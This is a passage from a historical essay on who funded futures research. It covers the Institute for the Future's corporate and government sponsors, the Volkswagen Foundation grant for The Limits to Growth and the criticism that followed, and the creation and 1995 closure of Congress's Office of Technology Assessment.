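By then the founders were dispersing. Helmer had succeeded Davidson in 1970, and the headquarters moved to Menlo Park, California, that year. Roy Amara, an engineer from the Stanford Research Institute, became president in 1971 and stayed until 1990. Helmer ran the Connecticut office until he left in 1973. Gordon had left in 1971 to start the Futures Group, which helped companies and governments make strategic decisions (Cleghorn 2024, *Remembering Ted Gordon*).

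### Who paid for the early reports

The Institute for the Future's published list of reports gives a sponsor in brackets after many titles. Online Archive of California's *Institute for the Future* adds dates and a second series, the "special reports", which the institute wrote mainly for particular clients. The table uses both sources to count reports by sponsor, covering 32 public reports and 71 special reports from 1969 through 1976.

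| Year | Public: government | Public: companies | Public: other | Special: government | Special: companies | Special: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1970 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 1971 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 1972 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1973 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 1974 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1975 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 11 | 4 |
| 1976 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
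| Total | 17 | 11 | 4 | 12 | 31 | 28 |

"Other" includes foundations, associations, mixed groups of sponsors, abbreviations that cannot be identified with confidence, and reports that name no sponsor. Three reports have dates that are clearly wrong, so they are grouped in the table with the reports filed next to them.

The institute worked for companies and governments from its first full year, so its contract work began before the Ford money ran out. Government agencies sponsored about half of the public reports. Companies were the main sponsors of the special reports, especially in 1975 and 1976, when they sponsored 22 of 38. Governments sponsored only four reports across both series in those two years.

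Company work also moved out of public view. In the early years, the institute sometimes wrote a special report for a company and later issued a public one on the same subject. Owens-Corning Fiberglas, which makes insulation, received a forecast of the housing market in July 1970, and a public report with almost the same title followed in January 1971. But between March 1972 and October 1981, no company appears as the sponsor of a public report, apart from Exxon's education foundation. The October 1981 report, a survey of teleconferencing rooms for the telephone company AT&T, had begun as a special report in 1978.

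### How the subjects follow the sponsors

Most of the subjects relate to the sponsor's business. AT&T paid for a forecast of the telephone industry from 1970 to 1985. Owens-Corning also commissioned a study of plastics and competing materials. The Swedish insurer Skandia wanted to know what economic losses computer systems might cause. The sponsor of a report on newsprint to the year 2000 appears only as "MB", probably the Canadian paper maker MacMillan Bloedel.

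The same was true of public sponsors. A Connecticut research commission paid for reports on the state's issues and opportunities and for a simulation game about state policies. The Canadian government paid for four workshops that showed how futures research could help its planners. The U.S. National Science Foundation (NSF) sponsored studies of bankruptcy reform and no-fault car insurance.

Some of the NSF's money went to the institute's work on forecasting methods, including cross-impact analysis, which addresses a weakness of Delphi. A Delphi panel usually estimates the date of each event separately, although one event may make another more or less likely. In a cross-impact study, forecasters estimate the probability of each event and how much its occurrence would change the probabilities of the others. They can then simulate the events many times, adjusting the remaining probabilities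 as each event happens or fails to happen. Few companies had a reason to pay for a general method that their competitors could also use, so the work was well suited to public funding.

A sponsor's position could also shape how the institute framed a question. In June 1970 the institute delivered a forecast to the NSF on facsimile newspapers, which a machine would print in the reader's home. The newsprint report, finished eighteen months later, also concerned the future of newspapers, but it started from a product that the new technology might replace rather than from the technology itself.

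This is what one would expect of contract research. It shows agenda influence but not sponsorship bias, because one cannot tell from a title whether the forecast favored the sponsor. Testing for bias would require comparing the institute's forecasts for companies with its forecasts on the same subjects for other sponsors, and few such pairs exist.

In June 1975 Andrew Lipinski, one of the institute's main forecasters, completed a special report for the gun maker Remington Arms on the future of hunting and firearms possession. A month later the institute issued Lipinski's working paper *The Future of Hunting and Gun Control*. Neither list names a sponsor for the working paper. The paper itself may have mentioned Remington, but someone who found it through either list would have no reason to suspect that a gun maker had just paid its author to study the same subject.

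The count has other weaknesses. It measures the number of reports, not their funding, so one large federal contract may have been worth more than a dozen company studies. It also treats DuPont's four volumes as four reports. Counting each multivolume study once would reduce the company total in the public series from 11 to 8. Four report numbers are missing from the public series. Fifteen special reports have no named sponsor, though some, such as a 1976 report on disposable packaging, sound like company work.

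The count also leaves out the institute's papers and working papers, which rarely name a sponsor. Some came out of contracts, but the staff also seem to have had room to follow their own interests. Gordon, for example, wrote about possible futures of American religion, and Amara about the social responsibility of business. Counting only the sponsored reports therefore makes the institute look more dependent on its clients' questions than it was.

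### From contracts to subscriptions

Single contracts are an uncertain way to pay salaries because each one ends. In 1973 the institute tried a shared study, Project AWARE, which resembled the multi-client program Hudson had launched four years earlier. Clients received the same summaries of the data, and the institute wrote separate overviews for Scott Paper, Lever Brothers and Monsanto. It later added reports on particular subjects. Chase Manhattan received four in September 1975: two on banking, one on consumer spending and saving, and one on financial opportunities in agribusiness.

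The Corporate Associates Program began in 1975 for companies that wanted continuing help with long-term trends. From 1978 it had a regular product, the Ten-Year Forecast. Annual memberships give an institute steadier income than separate contracts, but members expect something that nonmembers can't get. Institute for the Future's *2001 Ten-Year Forecast* (2001) is marked as proprietary to members of the program. Institute for the Future's *2003 Ten-Year Forecast* (2003) included a chapter on why every company needs to understand the health economy.

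Stanford Libraries has placed digital copies of the special reports under a 75-year embargo. Visitors can read the originals in the library's reading room but may not reproduce them.

### A lost purpose or a way to survive?

Some of the institute's later work is hard to reconcile with its prospectus. In 1976 it reviewed industries in which the chemical company Celanese might want to buy other firms. In 1985 and 1986 it forecast the markets for cough syrup and for cordials and liqueurs on behalf of a New York advertising agency. Herbert Smith, a sociologist who studied the forecasting business in the 1980s, noted that the proprietary Ten-Year Forecast had replaced the open state-of-the-union format. He thought the institute had turned back to business for funding because public money had become scarce.

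Institute for the Future's *Future Now*, however, argues that the institute's shared-cost programs continue its tradition of social impact, and cites Superstruct, an online game in which almost 7,000 people imagined new institutions for dealing with global threats. The institute's lists of its reports are better evidence, because they show public work in every decade from the 1970s to the 1990s. The institute studied how telecommunications could help people with developmental disabilities, wrote a strategic plan for the public library in Woodland, California, and examined health care for the state's poor. The Ford Foundation returned to sponsor a 1978 report on textile trade agreements.

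Paid work could also be farsighted. In 1971 Baran described home shopping, banking, news and restaurant reservations over a communications network. The Institute for the Future's *Forecasting the Internet* presents this as proof of his vision, and the list is impressive for its time. But the money came from ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, so the example supports contract research in general more than work for companies. The embargo makes it hard to tell how good the company forecasts were.

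Clients almost certainly kept the institute going, since nothing suggests that a foundation was ready to support it for decades. It still did public work when a foundation or government agency would pay for it, but it largely lost the kind of project Helmer had wanted most, a regular and open account of where the whole country was heading. Many people might have read such a report, but no single client had enough reason to buy it. Once Russell Sage's support ended, the institute put its general forecasts into a product for members.

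Amara seems to have felt the loss. In 1984 he wrote that futures research was in abeyance, and that over the next decade it should focus on the public sector, where the need was greater. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation soon paid for work of this kind, a large study of the future of American health care. The institute published it in 1986 and 1987, while also working for Procter & Gamble, Apple and Eastman Kodak.

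## One foundation grant for one study: The Limits to Growth

In November 1970 the Volkswagen Foundation in Hanover, West Germany, agreed to fund a computer model of the world's future at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It restricted the grant to that one project and called the money a one-time and final payment. The project led to *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a short book that warned that population and industry could not keep growing for another hundred years. The book sold about 12 million copies in more than 30 languages, and many critics wanted to know who was behind it.

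The MIT team worked for the Club of Rome, a private circle of scientists, officials and business leaders. Aurelio Peccei, an Italian industrialist, and Alexander King, a Scottish chemist at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, founded it in 1968. Its executive committee chose the members and allowed no more than 100. Peccei had joined the carmaker Fiat in 1930 and later directed its Latin American operations. Oltmans (1974) notes in *Die Grenzen des Wachstums. Pro und Contra*, a book of interviews about the study, that Peccei also headed the office-machine company Olivetti from 1964 to 1967 and chaired a consulting firm.

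### Two applications

Peccei first tried to persuade politicians in private. In 1969 and 1970 he approached 18 of them, including the Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau. They tended to agree with him and then do nothing, according to *Von Unsinn bis Untergang* (Hahn 2006), a history of the book's German reception that draws on the foundation's files. Peccei decided that people needed "shock treatment" and that a study of the state of humanity could supply it.

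The systems scientist Hasan Ozbekhan wrote the first plan. He listed 47 connected world problems and proposed to study them with the Delphi method, using the computers of the Battelle Institute in Geneva. He expected this to take 15 months and cost $900,000.

The Club asked the Volkswagen Foundation for money. Eduard Pestel, a professor of mechanics in Hanover, had a conflict of interest because he belonged both to the Club and to the foundation's board, which decided on grants. A speaker at the 1973 Friedenspreis des Deutschen Buchhandels, the German book trade's peace prize, named him among the seven people to whom the Club mainly owed its spirit.

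The board turned the application down on June 26, 1970. It wanted to know what German scientists would do in the project, what Battelle's role would be, and whether other funders could share the cost. But according to Hahn, Pestel's urging led it to give the Club 200,000 Deutschmarks (DM) for preparatory work.

The Club then changed its method. Jay Forrester, an MIT engineer who had built computer models of companies and cities, attended its meeting in Bern that June. He invited the members to MIT to see how his approach, system dynamics, worked, but told them not to come unless they would stay two weeks. On his way home he sketched a world model with five variables. He showed the visitors simulations in July, and Pestel later recalled how much they impressed Peccei. In every run, growth ended in collapse sometime in the following century, whatever technical remedies Forrester added.

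Dennis Meadows, a former student of Forrester's who was not yet 30, wrote a two-page proposal for a project that he would direct. Ozbekhan found the model superficial and left both the project and the Club. The Club submitted a new application on October 19.

The foundation's reviewers had serious doubts about the project in both applications. One thought there was too little data to show how the parts of the world system affected each other, so most results would rest on what seemed plausible. The reviewer also complained that a global model averaged over countries at very different stages of development and could not show what a poor country should do. Others called it a project by technocrats for technocrats and wanted sociologists to take part. Another criticized it as a vague catastrophe scenario that would hold all of humanity responsible without naming the interests and conflicts behind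 particular problems. This reviewer suggested that industries hoping to profit from solving social problems should pay for the work instead.

The board approved the second application in early November because of its method. Nearly all the reviewers welcomed the switch to system dynamics, and several thought that ordinary scientific standards did not fit such an unusual project. The foundation later made systems research one of its funding priorities.

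### What the foundation paid

According to Hahn's archival figures, the foundation gave DM 200,000 in June 1970 and DM 775,000 in November, or DM 975,000 in all. *How To Rock the World. Limits to Growth and its Impact* (Uekötter 2012) also puts the cost at a little less than a million Deutschmarks. At the official exchange rate of DM 3.66 to the dollar, the total was worth about $266,000, less than a third of Ozbekhan's budget.

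Some sources give larger figures. *How a book has been changing the world* (2022), on a German government website, puts the foundation's contribution at around $800,000. The Volkswagen Foundation itself put it at nearly $1 million in a speech at a winter school on the book. Both figures look like amounts in marks mislabeled as dollars. *History of the Club of Rome* (Mbewe, Wambua and Yusuf, 2026) quotes a Club member who remembers a grant of $200,000 in July 1970. That is close to the dollar value of the November grant, but she may be thinking of the DM 200,000 from June.

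### A foundation named after a carmaker

The foundation exists because the West German government and the state of Lower Saxony both claimed to own Volkswagen after the war. They settled the dispute by turning the company into a joint-stock corporation and selling 60 percent of it to the public. In 1961 they used the proceeds to endow the foundation, which supports science. Each government kept 20 percent of the shares and assigned the dividends to the foundation. The two governments appoint its board, and the carmaker has no say over its grants.

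In 1970 the foundation was still called the Stiftung Volkswagenwerk, and it shared the name Volkswagenwerk with the company. A reader who noticed this and knew of Peccei's career at Fiat could easily mistake the study for one ordered by the car industry. The dividends also gave the foundation a real, if indirect, interest in Volkswagen's profits.

The Club did little to clear up such doubts. Humanistische Union's *Die Grenzen des Wachstums und die Systemfrage* notes that the Club's history and background stayed largely unknown, even while many people regarded it as a kind of moral and scientific conscience of the world. The left-wing critics Hahn quotes mostly attack the Club and capitalism in general, and give little attention to the foundation.

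### What the model computed

The MIT model tracked the planet's population, food production, industrial output, natural resources and pollution, and connected them in feedback loops. More industry, for example, helped farmers grow more food, but it also used up resources and added pollution, which reduced harvests and shortened lives. The team started from growth figures for 1900 to 1970 and ran the model forward to 2100. As Seefried (2011) explains in *Towards The Limits to Growth?*, the "standard run" assumed no major social, political or technical change. Within about a hundred years, population and industry overshot what the planet could support and then fell steeply. When the team doubled the assumed stock of resources, growth lasted longer until pollution ended it. Recycling and other technical improvements delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. The team concluded that people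 should deliberately stop the growth of population and capital, and turn to activities that need few resources, such as education and music.

### What the commission fixed in advance

Much of this design was in place before the main grant. Peccei and the Club wanted a study of the whole world over a long period, because they thought national governments dealt with problems one at a time and too late. Forrester's five variables date from the summer of 1970. The Club was also skeptical of growth when it framed the question. In *The Club of Rome on “The Limits to Growth” (1972)*, reproduced by German History in Documents and Images, the executive committee complains that people pursued growth while "blindly assuming" that their environment would permit it.

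Because the model had only one world population and one world food supply, it could show how much the world produced but not who got it. It could not, for example, represent a famine in one country during a surplus in another. Robert Jungk, who had complained in 1969 about the funding of futures research, called the study a breakthrough in forecasting and planning but objected that it left out the arms race and revolution.

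Time and money also influenced the choice of method, because Ozbekhan's plan was expensive and the Club wanted results within about a year. Seefried calls the move to Forrester a far-reaching decision because it more or less restricted the project to what researchers could express in numbers. Pestel later regretted that the Club had dropped Ozbekhan's approach, which could have included social and political factors explicitly.

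This is agenda influence, and most of it came from the Club. The foundation contributed by refusing the first plan and funding the second. Its reviewers had pointed out the weakness of a global average, but the board did not make the grant conditional on fixing it.

### Attacks on motive

Many critics on the left thought industrialists were trying to protect their position. Gerhard Kade, a West German economist, accused the Club of wanting to spread "a general mood of catastrophe" that would help capitalists reorganize production, for instance around nuclear power. Edgar Gärtner, who wrote about the Club for left-wing journals, thought the book was meant to prepare workers for "the reduction of real wages". In East Germany, the economic historian Jürgen Kuczynski mocked Peccei's humanism. "How grotesque it is," he wrote, that representatives of a profit economy should advocate zero growth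 in a world of hunger.

Other critics thought the rich countries were denying the poor ones the chance to grow. The Bariloche group in Argentina, whose members included Amílcar Herrera and Hugo Scolnik, argued that the demand for zero growth was meant to secure Western domination, and built its own world model in response. Jörg Goldberg, writing in a West German left-wing journal, acknowledged that the MIT team wanted to shift capital toward poorer countries. But because the team did not criticize capitalism, he thought its proposal amounted to "a program of neocolonialism".

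A third accusation was about political control. Socialists in Britain rejected the Club as a "technocratic elite". Wolf-Dieter Narr, a political scientist in West Berlin, argued that the model did not trace problems to particular social causes, so it allowed "almost arbitrary political manipulation" in the name of humanity's survival.

The accusation about control is the one best supported by Club members' own statements. Before the MIT project began, Peccei had called for "world planning", mainly by the United States, Europe, the Soviet Union and Japan. Seefried describes his idea as technocratic, Western-led and perhaps authoritarian. Anitra Thorhaug, a Club member, told Mbewe and colleagues that the plan was to warn leaders early by "whispering into the ears of those in power". But Peccei called the Club an organization "of thought and conscience" rather than power. Wanting to influence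 governments is different from wanting to rule, but the critics were right that nobody had elected the Club.

There is much less evidence that the Club wanted to lower wages or keep poor countries poor. Gärtner linked the Club to NATO partly because some of the Club's statements sounded like NATO's. Kade and Gärtner inferred the Club's purpose from whom they thought its message would benefit, but a message might help employers even if nobody wrote it for that reason.

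### Criticisms of the model

Kade published his accusation as the foreword to the German edition of a very different critique, in which a research group at the University of Sussex in England examined the model's assumptions. Christopher Freeman, one of the group's leading members, called *The Limits to Growth* "Malthus with a Computer", after Thomas Malthus, the English economist who argued in 1798 that population would outgrow the food supply. The group objected to "computer fetishism". A computer only works out what follows from the assumptions people put into it, and the group thought the MIT team had assumed too little technical progress.

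Pollution shows the disagreement most clearly. Total pollution is output multiplied by pollution per unit of output, so it grows at roughly the growth rate of output minus the rate at which pollution per unit falls. In one run, the MIT team assumed a single fourfold cut in pollution per unit. If output grows by 4 percent a year, it quadruples in about 35 years and cancels that cut. But if pollution per unit also falls by 4 percent every year, total pollution stops rising. The Sussex group added continuing progress of this kind to the parts of the model that lacked it, which postponed the collapse indefinitely.

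The MIT team replied that this progress was itself an assumption, since engineers would have to keep improving technology at an exponential rate without rising costs or long delays. The two groups disagreed about how far people can count on technology, and they could not settle that by running the model.

Economists had a related objection, that the book neglected prices. Wilfred Beckerman called it "a brazen, impudent piece of nonsense" for this reason. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises, and companies have a reason to recycle it, look for new deposits or use something else. The MIT team tested recycling and substitution in some runs, but as assumptions they set themselves rather than as responses to prices.

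Yale economist William Nordhaus examined the simpler model in Forrester's own book, *World Dynamics*. In a 1973 article, "World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data", he complained that Forrester had not drawn his relationships from empirical studies. He also showed that different assumptions about population, technology and substitution changed the results. Forrester and two colleagues replied the next year that Nordhaus had misread the model by comparing one part of its population equation with real data while ignoring other parts that acted at the same time.

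Herman Kahn's objection also concerned the mechanism behind the forecast, since he expected prosperity rather than scarcity to slow growth.

Pestel conceded at a public discussion in Mainz in September 1972 that about a third of the figures behind the model's relationships were "plucked out of the air", another third had reasonable support, and only the last third was clearly verifiable. The Club's executive committee had already admitted in the book that the model included few variables, left out social factors and gave too little weight to technology. Pestel and the American systems scientist Mihajlo Mesarovic went on to build a new model that divided the world into regions. King also stepped back from zero growth, saying that the immediate problem was to change the nature of growth rather than stop it.

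Some criticism rested on a misreading. Goethe-Institut's *The Prophets of Degrowth* repeats a common claim that the book predicted oil reserves would run out in 1990. The MIT team had calculated that, if consumption kept growing, known reserves would last about 20 years and five times as much oil would last about 50. Uekötter points out that the reserve estimates came from oil companies, and that the team warned readers that their model was extremely simple. The team described their graphs as indications of tendencies only. But they also insisted that their information was good enough to show how the system would basically behave, so it is not surprising that many readers took the collapse as a prediction.

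### Does the motive argument work?

A foundation that received dividends from a carmaker paid for *The Limits to Growth*, a warning against industrial growth, at the request of a club led by a Fiat manager. This fits badly with the simplest version of the argument, that money from industry buys findings that suit industry. The foundation could also foresee the warning, because Forrester's simulations had ended in collapse in July 1970 and one reviewer had complained of a catastrophe scenario before the board approved the main grant.

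Critics could still answer, as Kade did, that the warning served industry in a less obvious way, but a charge this flexible fits almost any result. William Irwin Thompson accused Kahn of serving corporations by forecasting growth, while Kade accused the Club of serving capital by forecasting the end of growth. Either man could have been right about his own case. But the Club's recommendation is evidence that it served industry only if a group that didn't serve industry would have been less likely to make it. Critics who would have made the same accusation whether the Club recommended growth or zero growth can't cite its recommendation as evidence of whom it served.

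The foundation's behavior during publication also counts against the idea that it steered the findings. When journalists began calling in February 1972, the head of its press department complained that she had to rely on copies of newspaper articles for information about the study. The foundation referred people who wanted the book to the publisher and had trouble getting copies itself. It had also said the grant was final, so the MIT team did not risk losing a renewal by displeasing it.

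Suspicion of the Club has a better basis, because it had more control. Steffen Harbordt, a social scientist who had advised the MIT team for four weeks, argued that the Club, as the client, had a decisive say over how the results were used. He thought the researchers should have drawn the political conclusions themselves instead of leaving so much room for the Club's commentary.

In 1970, Peccei was looking for a study that would shock the public. He was impressed by simulations in which growth always ended in collapse, and he pressed for the project to start quickly. This looks like selection, as with the drug companies that funded researchers who already used a convenient measure. Meadows's method had produced the kind of result Peccei wanted before the project began, so nobody had to pressure Meadows. This sequence is a stronger reason for caution than Peccei's career at Fiat, though the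 Club had also rejected Ozbekhan's plan for ordinary reasons of cost and time.

The model's defenders also sometimes questioned their critics' motives. One told Oltmans that reviewers feel obliged to disagree with an author because otherwise they would seem to have contributed nothing. This may explain some hostile reviews, but it does not rebut Beckerman's point about prices.

None of this changes the model's equations. If the MIT team assumed too little technical progress, the assumption would be just as wrong if a trade union had funded the study, and the Sussex group could test it without knowing who had paid. Hans Magnus Enzensberger, a left-wing writer and editor, shared the suspicion of the Club but criticized other writers on the left for treating the environment mainly as a matter of ideology, warning that "catastrophes cannot be fought with quotations".

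Critics who attack a study's motives can still expose real problems. They can show that the grant procedure was flawed, as it was here because Pestel sat on the foundation's board, even if the study turned out well. They can also lead readers to ask what the study left out. The critics who suspected a plot by rich countries were probably wrong, but they were right that a single global average hid the difference between rich and poor. Attacks on the donors behind AI forecasters today can be useful in the same ways.

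Motive also matters more when readers have to trust the researchers' judgment. Pestel estimated that a third of the data was guesswork, and a researcher's hopes or a client's wishes can influence guesses without anyone cheating. The team's technical papers came out in 1973, a year after the popular book. Until then, most readers could not check how the team had built the model, so it was reasonable for them to ask who had wanted the model built.

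The book's success did not give the Club a secure income. Mbewe and colleagues report that by 2012 it had been short of money for years. At one point its secretary general worked without a salary, and a Chinese entrepreneur unexpectedly helped keep it going.

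## Public money from a legislature: the Office of Technology Assessment

In October 1972, President Nixon signed a law that gave the US Congress its own office for studying the likely effects of new technologies. Congress ordered the studies of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), paid for them through a yearly appropriation and received the results, so the office never had to look for clients or apply to foundations. This kept it independent of companies and the president's departments, but it also meant the office had no other funder when Congress stopped paying for it in 1995.

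### Why Congress wanted its own experts

In the early 1960s Congress was approving ever larger sums for science and technology, including the race to the moon, but few members could judge what they were paying for. Much of their expert advice came from the executive branch. Senator Edward Bartlett of Alaska complained in 1963 that committees often relied on the same scientists who had conceived a program and would spend its money. *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (Kunkle, 1995) quotes similar complaints from both parties. Even the president's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, thought Congress could no longer deal with what the executive branch was doing.

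Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat who led a House subcommittee on science, thought Congress should study the good and bad effects of a technology before it spread. He called this "technology assessment" and was especially worried about the environment. Some business leaders thought assessment meant regulation and called it "technology arrestment". The economist Larry Ruff told the subcommittee that societies were too complex for any committee to trace the effects of technology, even past technology. He suggested charging polluters a fee instead.

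Daddario replied that he wanted information, not rules. He and his allies increasingly presented the office as a way to make Congress less dependent on the president. Charles Mosher, an Ohio Republican, told the House in February 1972 that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the experts of the executive agencies.

This argument persuaded Congress, but it also limited the office. Kunkle concludes that the wish for independent advice mattered more than concern about the environment, and that Congress therefore kept tight control. The office mostly answered questions from committees and did not look for dangers on its own initiative, although Daddario's original idea suggested that it would. It was independent of the agencies it studied, but Congress, which funded it, had a great deal of influence over what it studied.

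### How an assessment worked

An assessment usually began with a request from the chair of a congressional committee, who could also make a request on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. The office's board, or its director in consultation with the board, could also order a study. Ordinary members of Congress had no right to request one. *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (Graves and Schuman, 2020) reports that the office still received many more requests than it could handle.

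The request then went to the board for approval. The board had three Republicans and three Democrats from each chamber of Congress, and its chair alternated between the House and the Senate. A committee chair who wanted a study to use against the other party therefore needed approval from a board on which that party held half the votes.

Once the board agreed, the staff planned the study, hired contractors for parts of it and set up an advisory panel. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) describes panels that brought together experts and interested parties who disagreed. Outside experts reviewed the work before publication. The finished report set out several policy options and the likely consequences of each, because the office was not allowed to recommend one. Congress and the public received it at the same time. The process took about 18 months to two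 years.

The rules on publication gave OTA more editorial independence than Hudson had under its civil defense contracts. The law let OTA's board withhold material only to protect national security or under the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act.

Near the end, the office had fewer than 200 employees and a budget of about $22 million. It normally released about 50 reports a year. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) puts the office's total output at about 750 publications, including background papers, case studies and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments.

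The yearly appropriation worked much like general support, with at least one exception. For fiscal year 1978, Congress added what was in effect a restricted grant of $1 million for an evaluation of energy policy.

Some of the reports clearly affected legislation. Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican who sat on the board, said that the office's review of a computer purchase by the Social Security Administration had saved $368 million. He also credited it with studies showing that Medicare, the public health insurance program for older people, would save money by paying for pneumonia vaccines and Pap smears. His largest figure, $60 billion saved on synthetic fuels, is less convincing because he said only that the office's cautions had "helped" to secure those savings.

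### Early interference and the missile defense paper

The balanced board did not at first protect the office from party politics. Daddario, the first director, had resigned by 1977. That year a New York Times columnist accused Senator Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, of taking over the agency, and the board's Republican vice chair quit. Board members had also placed their own aides in the office. The board then gave up its role in hiring and in choosing advisory panels, and John Gibbons, who became director in 1979, tried to keep the office out of partisan fights. The Federation of American Scientists credits these changes with making the office trustworthy.

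In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. The following year the office published a background paper on whether lasers and similar weapons in space could provide that shield. Ashton Carter, the physicist who wrote it and later became secretary of defense, thought a near-perfect defense was very unlikely. The Pentagon asked the office to withdraw the paper.

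Gibbons sent the paper to three outside analysts, who praised it and told him not to withdraw it. The office refused the Pentagon's request. The Pentagon had no contract to cancel, which was the kind of protection Congress had wanted when it created the office.

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, attacked the paper in 1984. It accused the office of revealing sensitive information and of putting discrediting the missile defense program ahead of balanced analysis. It also cited experts from the program and from Los Alamos National Laboratory who questioned the paper's technical accuracy, and complained that Gibbons had chosen reviewers unsympathetic to missile defense. The last complaint is reasonable in principle, because choosing reviewers is an easy way to influence a verdict. But the program's own experts also had an interest in the answer, and the shield that Reagan described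 was never built.

Some Republicans remembered the dispute. Senator Jesse Helms said in 1988 that the office's work on missile defense was "both pernicious and distorted". The same year, the Associated Press called the office a "nonpartisan player" in a headline. A Republican congressman was still citing the Heritage report at a hearing in December 2019, as Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* (2020) recounts.

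### The votes of 1995

Republicans won control of the House in November 1994 for the first time in 40 years, after promising to cut wasteful spending and to shrink Congress's own staff. Graves and Schuman write that the new Speaker, Newt Gingrich, wanted to eliminate a congressional agency to give Republicans the moral authority to make deeper cuts elsewhere. The House did not appoint its six members to the OTA board that year.

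Representative Ron Packard, a California Republican who chaired the subcommittee on Congress's own budget, wrote a spending bill with no money for the office. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, led the effort to save the office and would have chaired its board if it had survived. He had run Corning Glass Works, whose foundation had helped pay for the Commission on the Year 2000. His slogan was "You don't cut the future". He proposed reducing the office's budget to $15 million and moving it into the Congressional Research Service, the part of the Library of Congress that answers members' questions.

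The House voted on his plan on June 21. *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995), a newsletter from the American Institute of Physics, reports that members first voted 228–201 to attach Houghton's terms to an amendment by Vic Fazio, a California Democrat. They then rejected the combined amendment by one vote, 213–214. Democrats protested that the Republican leadership had ignored two of their members who were still trying to vote. After an uproar, House leaders agreed to cancel the result.

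Before the repeat vote on June 22, Packard told members that the Speaker strongly opposed the amendment. He also warned that it would take $16.5 million from the Library of Congress, which would have to stop cataloging a quarter of its new holdings and cut its preservation program by 15 to 20 percent. The House approved the amendment anyway, 220–204. The Congressional Research Service's history wrongly reports that it failed.

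The Librarian of Congress, James Billington, fought Houghton's compromise, and a Senate committee also objected that it would harm the Congressional Research Service. Public agencies that depend on the same appropriation can become rivals when it shrinks, even if they respect each other's work.

In the Senate, Connie Mack of Florida, Packard's Republican counterpart, led the campaign to close the office. Ernest Hollings, a South Carolina Democrat, offered an amendment to keep it open with $15 million, but on July 20 the Senate voted 54–45 to set the amendment aside. The roll call in the Congressional Record's *Legislative Branch Appropriations for Fiscal Year 1996* (1995) shows that ten Democrats voted with the majority and ten Republicans voted to save the office. Harry Reid, a Nevada Democrat, called the office "a luxury".

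Negotiators from the two chambers agreed on July 27 to drop the office's money. Members could then only accept or reject the whole spending bill. President Clinton vetoed it on October 3 because he objected to Congress funding itself before it had finished the rest of the budget, not to protect the office. The House passed an identical bill on October 31 and the Senate on November 2, and Clinton signed it on November 19.

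By then the office had closed. *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors* (Leary, 1995) described staff packing boxes while they hurried to finish 60 to 65 reports before September 30. They could only photocopy some of the reports, and they had to abandon larger studies, including one on weapons of mass destruction in the hands of terrorists.

### Did neutrality kill the office?

*The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, by the political scientist Bruce Bimber, offers the best-known explanation of why the office tried to stay neutral. An expert who serves one politician has a reason to support that politician's position. OTA served many committees, whose members came from both parties and wanted different things. Taking one side would have angered members on the other, who also controlled its budget. Neutrality was therefore the safest strategy, whatever the staff privately thought.

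But neutrality also meant that no party or interest group owed the office anything. As Gibbons put it in 1995, "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one." Both sides in a debate could quote the office's reports without being able to count on its support.

Bimber (1998), in *The Death of an Agency*, adds that Congress chose to close the office because it had a tiny budget, little public visibility and no constituency. American agencies rarely close, because someone who benefits from them usually fights to keep them open. Closing this one let Congress look thrifty without confronting a powerful group.

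Budget symbolism is therefore part of Bimber's explanation, although others sometimes present it as an alternative. The evidence for it is strong. The office's $22 million budget was about 1 percent of what Congress spent on itself, so closing it would save little. In April 1995, David Mason of the Heritage Foundation told a House committee that the office did "good work and useful work" and could be a model for other agencies, but that Congress should close it to justify cuts elsewhere. Republican leaders wanted to close something for its symbolic value, and they chose this office partly because it lacked a constituency.

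However, neutrality alone cannot explain the choice. The Congressional Research Service, the General Accounting Office (GAO) and the Congressional Budget Office were also supposed to be neutral, and all three survived, though between 1994 and 1996 the GAO lost about a fifth of its staff and the research service about an eighth. The research service answered questions from every member, and Congress needed the budget office's cost estimates to apply its own rules. Immediately after the vote on Houghton's plan, the House turned to an amendment that would give the budget office another $1.1 million for this work.

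OTA had far fewer direct customers, and the election removed many of them from power. Democrats had chaired every House committee for 40 years, so in January 1995 all the House chairs who could request studies lost that position at once. Leary reported that many of their Republican successors knew little about the office. The Federation of American Scientists argues that OTA closed for "lack of demand". Demand was low among ordinary members, but committee leaders had been sending the office more requests than it could accept. The rule restricting who could request studies had limited the number of requests, but it had also kept most members from learning what OTA could do for them.

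The votes suggest a second correction to Bimber's theory. The neutral office had defenders, including 220 members of the House, but none who controlled the final bill, because the Speaker and the chairs of both spending subcommittees wanted the office closed. The theory works better as an explanation of why nobody powerful was willing to fight for it than as a claim that nobody cared.

Packard argued publicly that other agencies already did the OTA's work, a charge a Senate chairman had also made in 1979. But those agencies did not take over the work after 1995, which suggests they had not already been doing it. The GAO did not publish its first technology assessment until 2002. Opponents also named the National Academy of Sciences as a substitute, although federal agencies pay for most of the National Academies' work. Daddario had complained in 1963 that the academy was much closer to the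 executive branch than to Congress.

The complaint about speed was fairer. Robert Walker, the Republican who chaired the House Science Committee, said that reports often arrived after Congress had written the legislation. A Congress lasts two years, so a committee could easily spend most of one waiting for a report. Roger Herdman, the office's last director, admitted that reports sometimes came late, but pointed out that researchers also gave interim reports and testimony. Panels and outside review took much of the time, but they also made the reports credible. Slowness probably lost the office some supporters, but it had been slow for years without Congress closing it.

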